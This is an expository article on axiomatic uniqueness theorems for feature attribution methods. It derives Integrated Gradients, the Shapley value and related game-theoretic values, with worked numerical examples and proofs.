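# Axiomatic Uniqueness Theorems for Attribution Methods and the Aumann-Shapley Value

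## The attribution problem and its axioms

An attribution method is a rule that divides a model's output among its inputs. If a neural network takes a photograph as input and returns a score for the label "fireboat", an attribution method gives each pixel a number, positive or negative, for its share of that score. Engineers use these numbers to debug networks, and a doctor can use them to see which part of a retinal scan led a network to its grade. Many attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. One way to choose among them, which comes from economics and game theory, is to state a few conditions (axioms) that a reasonable method should meet and then prove a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only one method, or one family of methods, meets them all.

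The best-known case is Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Its formula is the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 as part of their theory of games with a continuum of players. Economists later used it to divide joint costs.

### The problem

Let F be a function that takes n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a single number. A network with many outputs, such as one score per label, counts as many functions, and an attribution concerns one of them at a time. An attribution method A takes the input x, a baseline x′ (a reference input for comparison with x) and the function F. It returns n numbers, where Aᵢ(x, x′, F) is feature i's share of the change from F(x′) to F(x). The method uses a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind what would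 have happened without that cause. For an object-recognition network, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline.

For a linear function F(x) = b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, feature i clearly accounts for bᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) of the change in F. Replacing bᵢ with the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ at x is a natural way to extend this to nonlinear functions, but the sum of the attributions can then differ substantially from the change in F. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the product of the amount, the foreign price and the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each partial derivative at the final values by the change in its variable assigns 18 to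 the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These attributions add up to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86.

### Five axioms

Completeness rules this out. It is the condition that the shares add up to the change they are meant to divide:

Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).

With it, a share of 12 means 12 units of output. Game theorists call the same condition efficiency.

Linearity is the condition that A(x, x′, αF + βG) = αA(x, x′, F) + βA(x, x′, G) for any two functions F and G and any numbers α and β. If a model is a weighted average of two others, its attributions should be the same weighted average of theirs. Writers on cost sharing often assume only the case α = β = 1, called additivity. Additivity lets an analyst treat the sub-processes of a system separately.

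Dummy: if F does not vary with xᵢ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0. A feature that has no effect should get no credit.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they compute the same function, that is, if F(x) = G(x) for every x. Two different sets of weights can produce the same function, and chance differences in initialisation may determine which set training reaches. Attributions should not depend on those differences.

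Sensitivity(a) requires that if x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) ≠ 0, because only feature i can account for the difference in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues held that completeness implies sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is not true of methods in general. A rule that always assigns the whole change in output to feature 1 is complete, but it gives feature 2 zero even when only feature 2 changes. The implication needs the further premise that features which stay at their baseline value receive nothing, which IG satisfies. A recent survey, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still derives sensitivity(a) from completeness alone.

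Researchers turned to axioms because attribution methods are hard to evaluate by experiment. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops, since a good method should find the pixels that matter. But the score may drop because the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network may well recognise a cabbage butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and a faithful method would then fail the test. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no experiment they could think of separated the faults of the method from those of the network or of the altered data. By contrast, a proof that a method satisfies completeness holds for every dataset, although it doesn't test the network or the data.

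### Failures of earlier methods

The plain gradient fails sensitivity(a). An example is the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays constant after that. The output is therefore 1 higher at the input 2 than at the baseline 0, and because x is the only variable, sensitivity(a) requires its attribution to be nonzero. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so x receives no attribution.

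DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) avoid the flat spot. Both start from the output and distribute the score backwards, layer by layer, and both replace the slope at a point with what Sundararajan and colleagues call a discrete gradient, a ratio of finite changes. Their complaint against both is that the result depends on how the network is wired. Their example is a pair of networks:

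f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f and g both return 0 when x₁ < 1 and agree everywhere else, so they are the same function. Its value at (3, 1) is 1. The shares below are calculated from finite changes relative to the baseline (0, 0). In f, the argument of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. x₁ contributes 3 to the change in the argument and x₂ contributes −1, so their shares are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the argument goes from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1, and the contributions are 2 and −1, so the shares are also 2 and −1.

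Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 explanation is that the chain rule fails for discrete gradients. This is correct for units with several inputs, as here, where each input's separate contribution is multiplied by one ratio for the whole unit. But the inequality they print to show it has only one intermediate quantity, so the middle terms cancel and the two sides are equal.

Deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, which also send a signal backwards, fail sensitivity(a) on the same example. With x₁ fixed above 1, f falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1, yet both methods attribute zero to x₂ because they block negative signals at each ReLU.

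This criticism needs qualifying for LRP, which is a family of propagation rules. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one of them, the ε-rule, is the chain rule with each nonlinearity's derivative replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the derivative (1 above zero, 0 below). In a network of plain ReLUs, the ε-rule therefore reduces to gradient times input, which does not depend on the wiring. It gives (3, −1) for both f and g, so the 2017 pair is not a counterexample for this rule.

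Other versions do fail. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a VGG19 image classifier set up so that the score for one cell of a grid has no connection to the other cells. Adding a purpose-built linear layer leaves the function unchanged. But under the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance only through positive contributions, the layer moves nearly all the attribution into the disconnected cells, so the method also violates dummy there.

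The problem also occurs in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a variant that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24, computing the product as (x₁x₂)x₃ gives shares of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. A small attention network trained on handwritten digits showed the same dependence on the brackets. The paper's preferred benchmark, leave-one-out, measures the drop in output when one feature is removed. It is invariant to implementation, but it fails completeness because in this example it assigns 24 to each factor, for a total of 72.

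*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) sets out a defence of propagation methods. These methods pass messages through a network, so their results depend on its structure by design. Where that is unwelcome, one can first rewrite the network in a canonical form that computes the same function. This helps with redundant arrangements such as a batch-normalisation layer next to a convolution, but it is less clear what the canonical bracketing of a triple product would be. Implementation invariance is the right requirement for someone who asks only how the output depends on the inputs, but someone studying how a particular network reaches its output may want the attributions to reflect its structure.

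### Integrated Gradients

IG keeps the gradient, which depends on the function alone, but collects it along the whole straight line from baseline to input instead of reading it off at the end:

IGᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In practice, one averages the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. For the flat function above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so IG gives 2 · ½ = 1, as it should. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g, and it attributes 8 to each factor of the triple product regardless of how the product is bracketed.

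Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear, and the dummy axiom holds because the integral of zero is zero. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals. At time t, the path is at the point γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). By the chain rule, F(γ(t)) changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)). Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

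The argument needs the derivatives to exist along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that F be differentiable almost everywhere in the input space, which is not quite enough. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give the counterexample of max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The function is not differentiable where x₁ = x₂, which holds at every point on the straight line between these inputs, so IG is undefined.

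A small example is useful for comparing methods. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, with input (3, 2) and baseline (0, 0), so that there are 18 units to divide. On the line, x₁ = 3t and x₂ = 2t. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 12t², and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁² = 9t². Hence

IG₁ = 3 · ∫₀¹ 12t² dt = 12 and IG₂ = 2 · ∫₀¹ 9t² dt = 6.

Gradient times input gives (36, 18) here, three times too much in total.

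### The parts of a uniqueness theorem

IG can satisfy a set of axioms without being the only method that does. A uniqueness theorem has four parts: a class of functions, a class of methods, a list of axioms, and a proof that some method in the class satisfies the axioms (existence) and that no other does (uniqueness).

For functions of the form F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), Sun and Sundararajan give a short proof that exactly one method satisfying completeness also satisfies the additivity and dummy axioms. By additivity, the share of feature i in F is the sum of its shares in f₁, …, fₙ. By dummy, its share in every term except fᵢ is zero, and the other features have no share in fᵢ. By completeness, feature i then receives all of fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ′). This proves uniqueness, and checking that the formula satisfies completeness and both axioms proves existence. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic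 method and its recent applications to game theory*, also discusses whether the axioms in such a result are independent of one another. Dummy, at least, is not redundant here, because without it a method that splits every change equally among the n features would also qualify.

Changing the functions, the methods or the axioms can change the result. For example, the short proof does not apply to x₁²x₂, where the two features interact. If x₁ rises from 0 to 3 before x₂ changes, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all 18. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all 18. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives (9, 9), and this rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy just as IG does. For the simpler function x₁x₂ at the same input, both rules give (3, 3). Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two rules coincide exactly when F is the sum of a multilinear function,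 in which no variable appears to a power higher than the first, and terms that each depend on one variable. Their axioms determine a unique method only within that class, because outside it the two rules differ and both still satisfy the axioms.

The class of methods matters as much. In cost sharing, a larger demand never lowers the total cost, and theorists admit only methods that never charge anyone a negative amount. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so attribution methods must be allowed to assign negative shares, which enlarges the class. Lundstrom and colleagues traced the failure of the 2017 uniqueness claim to this difference. The definition of the class can also include an axiom without stating it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a method as operating on a function rather than a network, so every method in their class satisfies implementation invariance automatically.

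In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin keep additivity and dummy fixed and vary the other axioms. Adding scale invariance (the choice of units doesn't affect the shares) and demand monotonicity (asking for more never lowers one's own share) leads to methods based on orders of arrival, the family that includes the (9, 9) rule. Adding demand monotonicity and a cap on shares when the goods are homogeneous leads to serial cost sharing. Adding scale invariance and average-cost pricing, under which buyers of what is in effect the same good pay the same price per unit, leads to Aumann-Shapley. For someone who accepts additivity, dummy and scale invariance, choosing between (12, 6) and (9, 9) therefore amounts to choosing between average-cost pricing and demand monotonicity.

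## The Shapley value and its uniqueness proof

The rule that divides x₁²x₂ into (9, 9) is an instance of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Game theory assumes that players can put a value on every prospect they face. Shapley reasoned that having to play a game is itself such a prospect, so the theory needs a number for what a game is worth to each player. He proved that a few simple conditions determine this number for every game with finitely many players.

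### Games and joining orders

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives each coalition S (any subset of N) a worth v(S), with v(∅) = 0. The worth is what the members of S can obtain without the others. A value is a rule φ that gives each player i a share φᵢ(v) in every game v. In feature attribution, the players are features, and a simple choice for v(S) is the change in output when only the features in S move from their baseline values to their input values. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 2), this gives v(1) = v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 18, where v(12) is short for v({1, 2}).

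When player i joins a coalition S, its worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. To find the Shapley value, let the players join one at a time, note what each adds to those already present, and average over all n! orders. Take three players with v(1) = 4, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 9, v(13) = 4, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 12:

| Order | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
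|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Player 3 adds something only when players 1 and 2 are both present already, which happens in two of the six orders.

The marginal contribution depends on who came earlier but not on the order in which they came. If the players before i form the coalition S, they can arrive in |S|! ways, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The average over orders is therefore also a weighted sum over coalitions:

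φᵢ(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

For player 1, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition and for {2, 3}, and 1/6 for {2} and for {3}. The sum is 4/3 + 7/6 + 4/6 + 10/3 = 6.5, as before. The formula uses the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions, more than a million for 20 players.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Other ways of forming the coalition at random lead to other values. The Shapley weights correspond to choosing a size uniformly from 0 to n − 1, then choosing uniformly among the coalitions of the other players that have that size.

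### Shapley's theorem

The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares φᵢ(v) add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w), where the game v + w gives each coalition S the worth v(S) + w(S).

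Efficiency and null player restate completeness and dummy for games.

Shapley himself used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces. His efficiency axiom says that if players outside a coalition T add nothing to any coalition, so that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, then the shares within T add up to v(T). Taking T = N gives ordinary efficiency. If i is a null player, the axiom applies both to N and to N without i, so the shares in each add up to v(N) and i's share is zero. His symmetry axiom says that renumbering the players renumbers the shares in the same way. This implies the version above, because exchanging two interchangeable players leaves the game unchanged.

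The proof writes every game v as a weighted sum of unanimity games, v = Σ c_R u_R. For a nonempty coalition R, the unanimity game u_R gives a coalition the worth 1 if it contains all of R, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c_R is v(R) minus the sum of the coefficients of all smaller nonempty coalitions inside R, so one can compute the coefficients starting from the smallest coalitions. Game theorists call c_R the Harsanyi dividend of R, the part of R's worth that appears only once R is complete. At any coalition S, the weighted sum equals the total of the coefficients of the coalitions inside S, because only their unanimity games have the value 1 there, and this total is v(S) by construction.

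In the example, c₁ = 4, c₂ = 2 and c₃ = 0. The pair {1, 2} is worth 9, of which its members account for 6 separately, so c₁₂ = 3. The other two pairs add nothing. All three players together are worth 12, and the smaller coalitions account for 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so c₁₂₃ = 3. Hence

v = 4u₁ + 2u₂ + 3u₁₂ + 3u₁₂₃.

Now consider a value that satisfies the axioms, and apply it to a single term c·u_R. Every player outside R is a null player and gets zero. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency these add up to c. Each member therefore gets c/|R|, whether c is positive or negative. Additivity then fixes the shares in v:

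φᵢ(v) = Σ_{R ∋ i} c_R / |R|.

Player 1 gets 4 + 3/2 + 3/3 = 6.5, player 2 gets 2 + 3/2 + 3/3 = 4.5, and player 3 gets 3/3 = 1. Any value that satisfies the four axioms must give this division.

Averaging each player's marginal contributions over all orders gives a value that satisfies the axioms, so such a value exists. In each order, the marginal contributions add up to v(N), and a null player contributes zero. Swapping two interchangeable players in an order also swaps their marginal contributions, so their averages are equal. Marginal contributions in v + w are the sums of those in v and w, so the averages add too.

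The example corresponds to the function F(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). Each unanimity game corresponds to a product of variables. F is multilinear, so IG also gives (6.5, 4.5, 1) by Sun and Sundararajan's result.

None of the four axioms is redundant, since dropping any one allows a rule other than the Shapley value. Without symmetry, a rule could give players their marginal contributions in the single order 1, 2, 3, which assigns (4, 5, 3). Without the null player axiom, it could divide v(N) equally among all players. Without additivity, it could divide v(N) equally among the players who are not null. Without efficiency, it could double every Shapley share.

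Much of the proof relies on additivity, which relates the shares in one game to the shares in others. Someone who wants to explain one network may not care how the rule treats other functions. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that to determine the shares in v, it is enough to impose the axioms on the games that can be built from v's own subgames by adding and subtracting. The subgame on a coalition T gives each coalition S the worth v(S ∩ T), as if the players outside T were absent. In the example, 3u₁₂ is the subgame on {1, 2} minus the subgames on {1} and on {2}. Every other term can be built in the same way, so the proof needs only games of this kind.

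Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell replace the four axioms with one equation. As Hart explains, their approach gives each game a number P, its potential, and defines player i's share as the amount by which P falls when i leaves. The only requirement is that the shares add up to the worth of the full set of players. With P = 0 for no players, the potentials of the one-player games are 4, 2 and 0. For players 1 and 2 together, the requirement is (P − 4) + (P − 2) = 9, so P = 7.5. In the same way, P = 4 for players 1 and 3, P = 2 for players 2 and 3, and P = 8.5 for all three. The shares are 8.5 − 2 = 6.5, 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 and 8.5 − 7.5 = 1. One equation is enough because the definition already requires every share to be a difference in the same function P.

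### Young's theorem

Additivity is not obviously a principle of fairness, and Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced it and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) whenever player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w. The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Young recommended this result for applications in which the game changes over time, such as cost allocation, because a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition increases should not receive less.

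The proof uses strong monotonicity only to show that a player's share depends on nothing but that player's own marginal contributions. If player i's marginal contributions are the same in games v and w, the axiom applies in both directions, so i's share is the same too. In the zero game, where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game, and so also gets zero.

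The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity games in the sum. Suppose that the Shapley value is the only possibility for games with fewer terms than v. If some term c·u_R does not involve player i, deleting it leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, so i gets the same share as in the game without that term, which is the Shapley share by the induction hypothesis. The players who belong to every term are interchangeable, so they divide the rest of v(N) equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

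The example shows how this replaces additivity. Player 3 appears only in 3u₁₂₃, where the three players split 3 equally, so player 3 gets 1. The game 3u₁₂ + 3u₁₂₃ is worth 6, and players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in it, so they split the remaining 5 and get 2.5 each. Adding 4u₁ raises the total to 10 without changing player 2's or player 3's contributions, so they keep 2.5 and 1, and player 1 gets 6.5. Adding 2u₂ restores the original game without changing player 1's or player 3's contributions, so they keep 6.5 and 1, and player 2 gets 12 − 6.5 − 1 = 4.5.

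An earlier version, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), proves the theorem for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. Deleting a term can take a game out of this class, so Young wrote each game as a symmetric game minus positive multiples of unanimity games, and the induction removes the subtracted terms one at a time. Additivity and the null player axiom together imply that a player's share depends only on their own marginal contributions, because a player whose marginal contributions are equal in v and w is null in v − w. Young considered this property only slightly stronger than the null player axiom, but together with efficiency and symmetry it implies additivity.

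Symmetry remains necessary. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, a widely used application of the Shapley value to model features, claimed in 2017 that their version of strong monotonicity implies symmetry. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, refutes this with a rule that adds the features in a fixed order and gives each one its marginal contribution when it joins. A feature's share therefore cannot fall when all of its marginal contributions rise. But if each of two features yields 1 alone and both together yield 3, the rule gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second, although they are interchangeable.

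### Values from other axioms

Shapley's and Young's axioms lead to the same value, but other reasonable sets of axioms lead to different ones. Probabilistic values need not satisfy efficiency or symmetry. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines them as weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A player who adds the same amount to every coalition therefore gets exactly that amount. If the weights depend only on the size of the coalition, the result is a semivalue. The Shapley value is the semivalue with weight 1/(n·C(n − 1, |S|)), where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S| that player i can join.

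The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, is the semivalue that gives all 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these coalitions the same weight. In the example, player 1's marginal contributions are 4, 7, 4 and 10, with an average of 6.25. Players 2 and 3 get 4.25 and 0.75, so the three shares add up to 11.25 instead of 12. The difference comes from the term 3u₁₂₃. Each player completes this coalition only when both others are present, which is one case in four, so each gets 0.75 from the term instead of 1. Scaling the shares up to 12 would restore efficiency, but the scaling factor varies from game to game, so additivity would fail. The shortfall of 0.75 is a serious defect when the values are used to divide a model's output. It matters less in data valuation, another use that Liu and colleagues describe, if the aim is only to rank training examples by their effect on a model.

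Computation can also motivate an axiom. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose a rule that keeps efficiency but uses the worth of at most 2n + 2 coalitions, or 42 for 20 features. It first gives each player a provisional score, the average of what the player adds to the empty coalition and what the player adds last, to everyone else:

bᵢ = ½ [v(i) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N∖{i})].

A player whose contributions are both zero gets nothing. The other players, called boundary-active, equally split the difference between v(N) − v(∅) and the sum of the scores. In the three-player example, the scores 7, 5 and 1.5 add up to 13.5, which exceeds 12 by 1.5. Each player therefore gives back 0.5, and the result is again (6.5, 4.5, 1).

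Comparing ESENSC's axioms with André Casajus's 2011 characterisation of the Shapley value shows what ESENSC changes. Casajus uses efficiency, null player and differential marginality. Under differential marginality, the difference between the shares of two players i and j must be the same in two games v and w if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) equals w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j. Symmetry and additivity together imply differential marginality.

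The characterization of ESENSC keeps efficiency and null player but weakens differential marginality, which now applies only if i and j are boundary-active in both games and both games have the same set of boundary-active players. Hiraki and colleagues add two axioms. Pairwise interaction splitting requires the usual equal division when every unanimity game in the sum is for a coalition of at most two players. Information parsimony lets the shares depend on the worth of at most 2n + 2 coalitions. The Shapley value satisfies all of these axioms except information parsimony, which it fails when there are four or more players.

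For n ≥ 4, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. With one or two players, it coincides with the Shapley value. With three, there are 2³ = 8 = 2·3 + 2 coalitions, so information parsimony excludes nothing, and ESENSC and the Shapley value both satisfy the axioms even though they sometimes differ. The theorem also excludes games with no boundary-active player. In such a game, the axioms would give every player zero, which violates efficiency whenever v(N) ≠ v(∅).

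ESENSC is faster to compute than the Shapley value, but its main drawback is that it isn't additive. Take F(x) = x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ with every feature going from 0 to 1. Feature 4 adds 1 to every coalition, so its Shapley share is 1. Its ESENSC score is also 1, and the other three features score 0.5 each. These scores total 2.5, but the output rises by only 2, so ESENSC subtracts 0.125 from each score, which leaves feature 4 with 0.875. If the function were x₄ alone, ESENSC would give feature 4 a share of 1. The interaction among the other three features lowers feature 4's share without changing any of its marginal contributions, so ESENSC also violates Young's strong monotonicity.

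Hiraki and colleagues describe further losses. A feature that matters only in coalitions of intermediate size can get a share of zero. Shares can jump when a small change in the model makes a feature boundary-active. Shares can also be negative when no feature ever lowers the output. In one four-player game, ESENSC gives a player −0.05 where the Shapley share is 0.075.

How much this matters in practice depends on the interactions in the model. ESENSC equals the Shapley value whenever the sum contains only single players and pairs. In tests on Californian house prices and credit data, with up to 16 features, it stayed close to the exact Shapley values and was generally more accurate than common approximations. The largest housing test was a weak test of complex interactions because eight of its 16 features were random noise. The credit data had no added noise features and gave rank correlations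 close to 1. Hiraki and colleagues warn that ESENSC may underrepresent interactions in coalitions of intermediate size.

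## From many small players to an integral

The Shapley value treats each feature as one player, who is either absent or fully present. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ with input (3, 2) and baseline (0, 0), it uses F only at the four corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2). IG depends on how F behaves between the baseline and the input. The link between the two methods comes from games in which every player is too small to matter alone, such as a market with many traders. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to these games in *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974).

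### Games with a continuum of players

The players are now the points of the interval I = [0, 1]. A coalition S is a measurable subset of I, and a game v gives it a worth v(S), with v(∅) = 0. A measure μ gives each coalition a size, and the sizes of disjoint coalitions add up. The measure is non-atomic if every coalition of positive size splits into two smaller coalitions of positive size, in which case each single player has size zero.

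The worth of a coalition often depends on only a few such sizes, for example on how much land and how much labour its members have. In that case v = f∘μ, which means that v(S) = f(μ₁(S), …, μₘ(S)). Since a single player's share would usually be zero, a value φ gives a share φv(S) to every coalition, and the shares of disjoint coalitions add up. Aumann and Shapley used four axioms:

- Linearity: φ(αv + βw) = αφv + βφw.
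- Efficiency: φv(I) = v(I).
- Symmetry: renaming the players renames the shares in the same way.
- Positivity: if adding players never lowers the worth of a coalition, no coalition gets a negative share.

The null player axiom, which rules out equal division in a finite game, is missing. It isn't needed for that purpose in a continuum, where equal division is impossible. Suppose some division of 1 stayed the same under every renaming of the players, and split the players into three coalitions A, B and C, each containing a continuum of players. A renaming can exchange any two of the coalitions, so each gets 1/3. But another renaming exchanges C with A and B combined, so C's share of 1/3 would have to equal their combined share of 2/3.

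Aumann and Shapley proved that exactly one value satisfies the four axioms on a space of games called pNA. This space contains all polynomials in non-atomic measures without a constant term, and the limits of such polynomials. For these limits, two games are close if their difference rises and falls very little as a coalition grows from no players to all of them.

The main step of the proof finds the value of powers of a single measure. Let μ be a non-atomic measure with μ(I) = 1, and consider the game μ³, in which a coalition S has worth μ(S)³. The players can be divided into n coalitions of size 1/n, where size is measured by μ. Any two of these coalitions can be exchanged by a renaming that preserves μ and therefore the game. By symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is 1/n. A coalition of size m/n therefore gets m/n. Positivity covers the remaining sizes, because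 a coalition cannot get less than a smaller coalition inside it. Hence φ(μ³) = μ, and the same argument works for every other power of μ. Every product of measures is a linear combination of powers of measures, so linearity determines the shares for all polynomials in measures. Positivity also makes the value continuous on this space, which extends the result to limits of polynomials.

This is enough to divide the 18 units of x₁²x₂ without any integral. Let each feature be a mass of small players, with measures μ₁ and μ₂ of total size 1, so that the game is 18μ₁²μ₂. For positive numbers a and b, (aμ₁ + bμ₂)/(a + b) is again a non-atomic measure of total size 1, so it is the value of its own cube. Multiplying by (a + b)³ gives

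φ((aμ₁ + bμ₂)³) = (a + b)²(aμ₁ + bμ₂).

Both sides are polynomials in a and b. Equating the coefficients of a²b gives 3φ(μ₁²μ₂) = 2μ₁ + μ₂, so φ(18μ₁²μ₂) = 12μ₁ + 6μ₂. Feature 1 gets 12 and feature 2 gets 6, the same values as under IG.

The theorem does not extend to all games. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every player and 0 otherwise. Every renaming of the players leaves this game unchanged, so a value would have to divide 1 equally among infinitely many players, which is impossible. No value therefore exists on any space that contains this game, including the space of all games. Shapley built his proof from the finite counterparts of this game, the unanimity games.

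Uniqueness can also fail if the space is too small. One example is the space of all multiples of games μ − ν, where μ and ν are non-atomic measures of total size 1. All players together are worth 0 in each of these games, so positivity applies only to the zero game and excludes nothing. Giving each coalition its own worth satisfies the axioms, and so does giving it twice its worth. Neyman (2002), in *Values of games with infinitely many players*, surveys many spaces on which the value is unique and others for which he claims only that a value exists.

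### The diagonal formula

If f has continuous derivatives, the value of v = f∘μ is

φv(S) = ∫₀¹ Σⱼ μⱼ(S) · ∂f/∂yⱼ (tμ(I)) dt.

This is the diagonal formula. It uses the derivatives of f only at the points tμ(I), where a coalition has the same proportion t of every resource. These points form the straight line from zero to μ(I).

The line comes from how random orders behave when there are many players. Drawing each player's arrival time independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 produces a random order. If a feature consists of k players, the proportion who have arrived by time t has mean t and standard deviation √(t(1 − t)/k). At t = 1/2, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single player, 0.05 for 100 players and 0.0005 for a million. In the limit, when a player arrives at time t, a proportion t of every feature is almost surely already present. The derivatives of f at that point then give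 the player's contribution, and averaging over arrival times gives the integral.

Sun and Sundararajan describe the same effect geometrically. The Shapley value averages over walks along the edges of the box between baseline and input. If the walks instead follow the lines of a fine grid inside the box, nearly all of them stay close to the diagonal.

In Neyman's terms, a player's value is their expected marginal contribution to a perfect sample of size t, where t is uniform on [0, 1]. The uniform distribution carries over from the Shapley weights of finite games.

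Random orders are only a heuristic for a game with a continuum of players. To make the argument precise, one approximates the game by finite games, computes their Shapley values and takes the limit.

### Integrated Gradients as a limit

To derive IG, let feature i be a continuum of identical small players with measure μᵢ and total size 1. If a coalition contains a proportion yᵢ of them, feature i moves that proportion of the way from its baseline value to its input value. The game is then v = f∘μ with

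f(y) = F(x₁′ + y₁(x₁ − x₁′), …, xₙ′ + yₙ(xₙ − xₙ′)) − F(x′).

By the chain rule, ∂f/∂yᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ. All the players together have sizes (1, …, 1), so the diagonal corresponds to the inputs x′ + t(x − x′). For the coalition of all of feature i's players, μᵢ is 1 and the other measures are 0. The diagonal formula becomes

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

which is IGᵢ.

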